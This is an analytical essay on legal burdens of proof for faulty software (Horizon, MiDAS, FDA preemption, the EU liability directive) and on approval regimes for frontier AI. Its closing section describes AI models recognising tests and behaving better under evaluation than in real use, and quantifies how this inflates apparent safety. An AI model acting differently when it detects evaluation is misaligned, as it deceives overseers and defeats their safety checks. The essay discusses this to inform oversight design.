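Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, while the Post Office was installing an accounting program called Horizon in its branches.

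Sub-postmasters run many Post Office branches under contract, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. It often prosecuted them as well. Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption that the computer was working properly helped them establish the most important fact, that money was really missing. A sub-postmaster who disagreed needed evidence of a fault in the software, and Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, kept the records of its faults. Some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison.

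According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon software, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions therefore rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could have taken this rise as a sign that the software was recording false losses, but a better program that detected more real thefts would have produced the same rise.

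The fact that most computers work most of the time is weak support for the presumption, because courts don't see a random sample of what computers produce. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software reports a false shortfall in one account out of 4,000. The software would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but 30 people a year would still be wrongly accused. If another 30 were stealing, half of the accused would be innocent.

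Exposing the faults took a joint lawsuit by 555 people. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs initially left the claimants only about £20,000 each. Courts had overturned about a hundred convictions by the time Parliament quashed most of the rest with a special Act on 24 May 2024.

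The presumption still applies, even though the convictions have been overturned. In January 2025 the government asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Law Society Gazette reports that the justice ministry was concerned that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down. Probable Futures, a group of academics, proposed moving the burden to the prosecution with three tiers of scrutiny, the highest for complex probabilistic systems and the lowest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. That seems to address the ministry's concern well, since a court has much less reason to question the time on a text message than a disputed set of accounts. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government that opened it left office in 2026. No new rule seems to have followed by early December 2026.

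Restoring section 69 might not be enough. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports on a continuing dispute over convictions linked to Capture, another Post Office program. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. A duty to show that a computer works gives little protection if courts accept a routine assurance from the party relying on the computer.

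### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud. Until August 2015 it made many findings of fraud with no human check. The state then seized people's pay and tax refunds without due process, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

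Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. The state auditor separately found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. Neither rate necessarily applies to all cases, because innocent people are more likely to appeal and because, according to Government Technology, the error rate was lower, though still significant, where humans had been involved. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

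The agency acted on the findings and left people to rebut them. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that many couldn't do so in time because the agency hadn't properly told them they had been accused. When lawyers challenged the accusations, Carr writes, neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for them. If the agency had needed such evidence before taking anyone's money, it probably couldn't have acted on most of the false findings.

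The lawsuit took almost nine years. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people whose money the state had first collected on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded most of the victims. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages for this kind of constitutional violation if state law gave them no other remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the court had never held this before. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

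These people at least knew the computer was wrong, because they knew they hadn't committed fraud. But a woman whose scan the software wrongly cleared doesn't know it made a mistake.

### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

In the US, a patient's right to sue a device maker depends partly on how the device reached the market. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. A verdict under state law can count as such a requirement, because it may amount to a ruling that the company should have designed the device differently.

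In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device through 510(k), a process that tests only whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because this clearance hadn't imposed any specific safety requirement that a state verdict could contradict. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval review.

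*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite result. A catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery, and the Court ruled eight to one that he couldn't sue over its design or labelling under ordinary state law. The FDA had reviewed that particular catheter, and the company couldn't make changes affecting its safety without permission. Patients can still sue if a company broke the FDA's requirements, but the evidence is often in the company's files.

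Justice Antonin Scalia defended the result in *Riegel* by pointing out that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom the device helped. This is a fair concern when a device's failures are obvious, but when they are hidden, juries don't see most of the injured patients either, because those patients never reach court.

Requiring more proof before release can therefore leave patients with less legal recourse afterwards. The *Riegel* rule currently matters little for AI because so few AI devices have premarket approval. If the FDA required premarket approval for AI that replaces doctors, patients would gain the protection of a proper trial but lose most claims over errors that the trial was too small to detect.

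Congress could avoid this trade-off by requiring premarket approval for AI devices and still letting patients sue. Brand-name drugs also need FDA approval, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm to sue over a drug's warning label. The drug law has no clause like the one for devices.

### Proving that a missed tumour mattered

Even a patient who is allowed to sue has to show that the error changed her outcome. Suppose late detection of a certain tumour cuts the survival rate from 80% to 70%. Among 100 women whose tumours the software missed, 30 would die, and 20 of those would have died even with early detection. The chance that the error caused any particular death is therefore one in three. If a court requires each family to show that the error more likely than not caused the death, all 30 families lose, and the company pays nothing for the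 ten deaths the error caused. Some US states avoid this by compensating people for a lost chance of survival.

Few patients would get even that far. If one error in 200 led to compensation, and the average payment was $500,000, each error would cost the company $2,500 on average. The company would have no financial reason to spend $10,000 to prevent one. Lawsuits therefore do little to deter hidden failures.

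### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will make such claims easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but she still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

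A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can get a court order requiring the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts, though the maker can rebut them. The examples below involve a hypothetical patient whose tumour an AI program missed.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | Example |
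|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The maker won't release the program's output for her scan |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The maker skipped a required safety test |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | Defect | The program cleared her after reading a blank image |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | An update made the program miss small tumours, and hers was small |
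| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts can't establish why the program missed a clearly visible tumour |

If the same disclosure rule had applied to Horizon, withholding the error log would have counted against the Post Office. The last presumption matters most for AI. According to DataGuidance, a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

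But missing a tumour doesn't automatically make a program defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts will have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a program known to miss one tumour in ten. The Directive also doesn't define "likely". If courts take it to mean more than 50%, the families in the survival example would still lose.

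The rules also cover only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or personal data. They don't cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Someone in the position of Michigan's claimants could be compensated for diagnosed depression, but not for the benefits she lost.

A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. This helps people whose injuries are discovered late, although an overall limit also applies. But the disclosure rule doesn't require a hospital to tell a patient that software alone cleared her scan, and if she doesn't know that, she may never suspect the software. The hospital could tell her at almost no cost by adding a line to her results letter.

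### Which countries have adopted them

The Directive works through national laws, and many countries will miss the deadline of 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026) reports that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by the summer. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming to finish in the autumn and may have done so. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Patients there generally can't use the Directive to sue a private company until their country adopts it, though judges should interpret existing law to fit it as far as possible.

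National laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty in proving a claim might be enough to trigger the presumption (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Most countries with published laws or drafts let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland does not (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The Directive's version of this defence depends on what science could have revealed, so a company can't use it just because it never looked for the problem.

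### Do presumptions punish sound products?

Companies worry that presumptions will make them pay for harm that their products didn't cause. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has complained about vague legal standards and asked the European Commission to explain how the presumptions should work. A company may find it as hard to prove that a neural network was sound as a patient finds it to prove that it was faulty. AI makers could also be held to a stricter standard than the doctors their products replace, since a doctor is usually liable only if she was careless. If software missed 15 tumours where radiologists would have missed 20, its maker might still pay more compensation than the radiologists would have.

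When nobody can establish what went wrong, one side still has to lose. Suppose the product was defective in 60 of 100 such claims. If patients carry the burden of proof, 60 people with good claims lose, whereas if makers carry it, they pay in 40 cases they should have won. The Directive shifts the burden only after the patient has shown that a defect or causal link is likely, so courts should decide fewer cases wrongly if they judge likelihood well.

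Makers can also prepare a defence much more easily than patients can prepare a claim. A company can keep each scan and the version of the program that read it, then rerun the program and ask independent experts whether they would have seen the tumour. Chambers' *Defective by Design* argues that the presumption against makers who withhold evidence gives them a strong incentive to cooperate. The presumption may also lead them to test more before release, because a good clinical trial would help them in court.

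The worry that software will be held to a stricter standard than doctors is more justified. Courts could address it by comparing the software's error rate with that of competent radiologists when they decide how much safety people can expect. The Directive neither requires nor forbids this comparison, so guidance from the Commission would help patients as well as companies.

### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

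In 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive for fault-based claims. The text, reproduced in *EU AI Liability Directive*, would have harmonised rules on the burden of proof for people seeking compensation for damage caused by AI systems. It could have helped with claims against organisations that use AI, such as hospitals or benefits agencies, and with some losses that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

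Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that law mainly sets requirements such as checks before sale, and doesn't give injured people a right to compensation.

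## Do the device models fit general-purpose AI?

A regulator can test a medical device against its stated use. People may use the general-purpose models behind chatbots both to draft contracts and to ask about chest pain, and developers don't have to say what the models are for. Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the use its maker intends, so a company that makes no medical claims can often stay outside device law, even if millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms.

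A good test result is also harder to interpret when a model has so many uses. Suppose a company checks 30,000 random conversations and finds no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, the overall error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But if only one conversation in 1,000 is about drug doses, the sample includes about 30 of those, and the model could still make dangerous errors in nearly 10% of all drug-dose conversations.

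A product built on a general-purpose model can have a stated use, as UpDoc's insulin software does, and regulators can test it much as they test other devices. It's less clear whether the underlying model should need approval too.

### Where an "FDA for AI" fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approach that Tutt and others have proposed could work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test properly, and those that plan to release more products also want to keep the regulator's trust.

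This works for drugs because of several conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that other people can modify |
| Known developers | Companies that register their trials | Well known for now, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Measurable harms | Liver damage, for example, with decades of data | Some harms that nobody has seen or imagined |
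| Tests the regulator can observe | Registered trials in regulated hospitals | Mostly private tests, with patchy documentation |
| Few ways around the regulator | Insurers and doctors mostly stick to approved drugs | Developers could train models in secret or abroad |

The product is hard to define because a model can change after its developer has finished it. Another company can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Either can make it more dangerous. A regulator that reviewed every change would face thousands of applications, but one that reviewed only the original would miss some dangerous versions. Some rules cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Tech Policy Press calls this threshold "a screen, not a definition of risk", because a small amount of later training can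 add abilities without crossing it.

Changes to a model also make evidence about it harder to combine. Researchers can pool reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but if 500 companies have each modified a model, their incident reports may describe 500 different products.

Carpenter and Ezell's next concern is uncertainty about what could go wrong. Sometimes people can list the possible disasters but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, they may not even be able to list them all. The regulator of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when its stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming has the same weakness, since testers mostly look for problems they have already thought of. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule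 whenever someone can imagine the end of the world.

Finally, AI can cause harm before release and across borders. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it elsewhere. So a regulator might need to approve large training runs as well as releases. Even if one country regulates strictly, a dangerous model from another could still harm its people.

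### Why they still think it could work

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think the two biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of reliable indicators of catastrophic risk.

Enforcement looks more manageable, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which data centre owners could notice and report. The cost also limits how many companies a regulator has to watch, though this advantage will shrink as better methods make training cheaper.

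The risk of general-purpose AI is harder to measure, but drug regulators didn't start with good measurements either. A 1906 law let the US government remove bad drugs from sale, but it couldn't block them beforehand until 1938. Better pharmacology and statistics made stricter review practical. Registration and incident reporting for AI might similarly help regulators learn what to test. Countries can also tighten weak rules later. Europe used to accept less evidence for drugs than the US did, then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

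Learning gradually works only if small failures come before large ones, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst outcomes might be hard to recover from. That seems a good reason to require approval for systems that pose any of a short list of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, even before regulators know how to approve AI in general.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

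No US law requires a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so on paper a lack of evidence wouldn't delay a release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

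Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Cato Institute says the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the US, and that Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut them down. They returned on July 1. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision to impose the controls apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and didn't rest on formal tests or an agreed threshold.

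Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis that builds on his earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials were in effect deciding when the public could use a model, and after seeing what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch.

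OpenAI might have agreed without the threat, so its decision is weaker evidence than the export controls. But Conner's description seems fair, except that a normal licensing system tells applicants what they have to prove. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and didn't publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Anthropic could sell its models until an official objected, and then had to satisfy officials before it could sell them again. The government didn't have to publish its evidence at either point.

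Critics disagree about what should replace this framework. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) complains that the order built a workable structure but didn't make it mandatory. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory system without statutory authority. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is a serious gap because developers can't recall a model once people have copies.

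### Who checks high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act deals with the variety of uses by regulating many of them directly. Makers of high-risk systems must show before sale that the systems meet the Act's requirements, but many makers can do the assessment themselves. Amendments in 2026 postponed these rules by 16 months for the uses the Act lists and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
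|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric uses, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance | The maker if it fully applies the EU's recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | The outside body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

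A company that assesses its own system still has to prepare technical documents, manage quality and sign a declaration that it has met the rules. It also decides whether its own evidence is good enough. A program like Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall into the first row, so no outsider would have to examine it before an agency used it to accuse people of fraud. Authorities can inspect a system later, but by then it may have made thousands of decisions.

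General-purpose models have separate rules, which started to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by restricting or withdrawing a model. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become subject to the maker's duties for that use. This sensibly gives an open-ended model a stated purpose and someone to answer for it. It gives less protection to a person who asks an ordinary chatbot whether to go to hospital, because no company has declared that use.

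### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US government to have formal power to stop dangerous models. In June he said the executive order should have made testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposal that month would let the government block or reverse a release, while OpenAI's would not let the evaluator do either, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

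*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The other two principles would slow development, for instance by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

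The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Under this wording, if the tests are inconclusive, the government may not be able to show that the risk is unacceptable, and the model could go ahead. To put the full burden on developers, Congress would have to bar a model's release until its developer has shown that the risk is acceptable.

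Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. In September, Karpf (2026) had criticised Amodei in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* for comparing outside monitoring of Anthropic with bank supervision, because bank regulators are backed by government penalties. Bank regulators also have far more staff, and Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A law that let the government block models would answer Karpf's point about penalties, but someone would still have to hire and train the examiners.

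Others think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei's essay had rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

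### Safety cases

A safety case suits a general-purpose model better than a single trial does, because the developer can argue separately about each serious danger. For example, to support a claim that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, a developer might argue that the model and a separate filter each stop 99% of dangerous requests. If the two fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets through. But a cleverly disguised request may fool both. If the filter stops only half of the requests that get past the model, one in 200 gets through. A reviewer can see from the safety case that the argument depends on the two failing independently, and can ask for evidence that they do.

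The burden falls on the developer because an unsupported step counts against release. If nobody has shown that the filter is good, a regulator can refuse permission without proving that it is bad.

OpenAI has started to adopt this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results over others. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls for the research, internal use and release stages. Starting at the research stage makes sense because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, a model can be dangerous before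 anyone sells it.

If the developer also judges its own case, the burden of proof is much lighter than it looks. The company loses money if it rejects its own argument. Even honest staff may overlook a weak step in an argument they chose because it convinced them. This arrangement lacks an independent judge, a pass mark that the company can't change, and a penalty for going ahead without meeting it.

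In November OpenAI invited four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly recommends that at least one qualified outsider publish a review of a developer's tests and risk reports. Published reviews would make a bad argument harder to hide, and they would be more effective if a failed review automatically stopped the release.

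### Capture, retaliation and free speech

The Cato Institute fears that requiring a regulator to approve AI could lead to political retaliation, and that large companies could capture the regulator. The James Madison Institute argues that any choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The institute prefers voluntary tests by CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models to CAISI since 2024, but companies can refuse to take part.

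After the export controls, Cato called the informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A formal regulator at least has to follow known procedures, give reasons and hear appeals. Cato now wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the regulator. The Center for American Progress, on the left, also wants clear rules and access to the courts. Their agreement suggests that the danger of retaliation supports creating a narrow, public process more than it supports having no process at all.

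Delay is another concern. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months. If a model is useful for 12 months, users lose a quarter of the benefit to a three-month review. They lose about a twelfth to a 30-day review, which seems acceptable for a handful of the most powerful models but not for every update.

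The same essay argues that requiring approval for AI models could be an unconstitutional prior restraint, which is a government block on speech before it is published. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it's unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Those protections could reverse the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected and to act quickly. If judges applied this rule to AI models, the government would have to justify each refusal and might not be able to keep a standard of "not allowed until shown safe." A rule for software that sets insulin doses would probably be easier to defend in court than one for a model that writes essays.

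### Models that recognise tests

Nodule software processes a scan the same way whether it comes from a trial or a clinic. General-purpose models may be less consistent. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave better in tests than in real use. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that models were distinguishing between tests and real use more often than before. In some tests later that year, newer models behaved better than older ones but also stated more often that they were being tested. That makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

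A model can behave better in tests than in use without any plan to deceive. Tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or suspiciously convenient opportunities to cheat. If training rewards good behaviour when those features are present, a model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar because engineers had written software to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured emissions on the road. An AI model can learn such a rule without anyone writing it, so an inspector may find no line of code that reveals it.

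Suppose a developer runs 30,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, but the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in real use.

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Highest plausible rate of dangerous behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
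| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The developer usually doesn't know which row applies, because a model can detect a test without revealing this in its output. More realistic tests would help, as would methods for examining a model's internals, but neither can yet guarantee that a model that does well in a test will behave the same way in ordinary use.

The problem is worst when proof before release consists of benchmarks and red-teaming. A prospective trial is more reliable because the model deals with real patients and may have no sign that they are in a trial. This is a reason to require such trials for AI that replaces clinicians, even though they cost more.

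Comparison with an earlier product can be badly misleading when the newer model is better at recognising tests. Suppose two models each behave dangerously in 1% of real cases, but never when they recognise a test. If the older one recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 90%, their failure rates in testing will be 0.9% and 0.1%, so the newer model will look nine times safer even though it is equally dangerous in real use.

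Granting autonomy in stages tests the model on real cases, but nothing in its input must reveal which cases a person will review. If its instructions say that a physician approves every prescription, good behaviour at that stage is weak evidence of how it will behave at the next. Reviewers could avoid this by selecting cases at random afterwards and keeping any sign of the review out of the model's instructions.

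Monitoring after release is least affected by this problem, because it measures what the model does in ordinary use. It is much less suitable for biological weapons risks, where a single failure could be catastrophic, or for open models that nobody can withdraw. In those cases regulators have to decide before release, using tests that may make a model look safer than it is.
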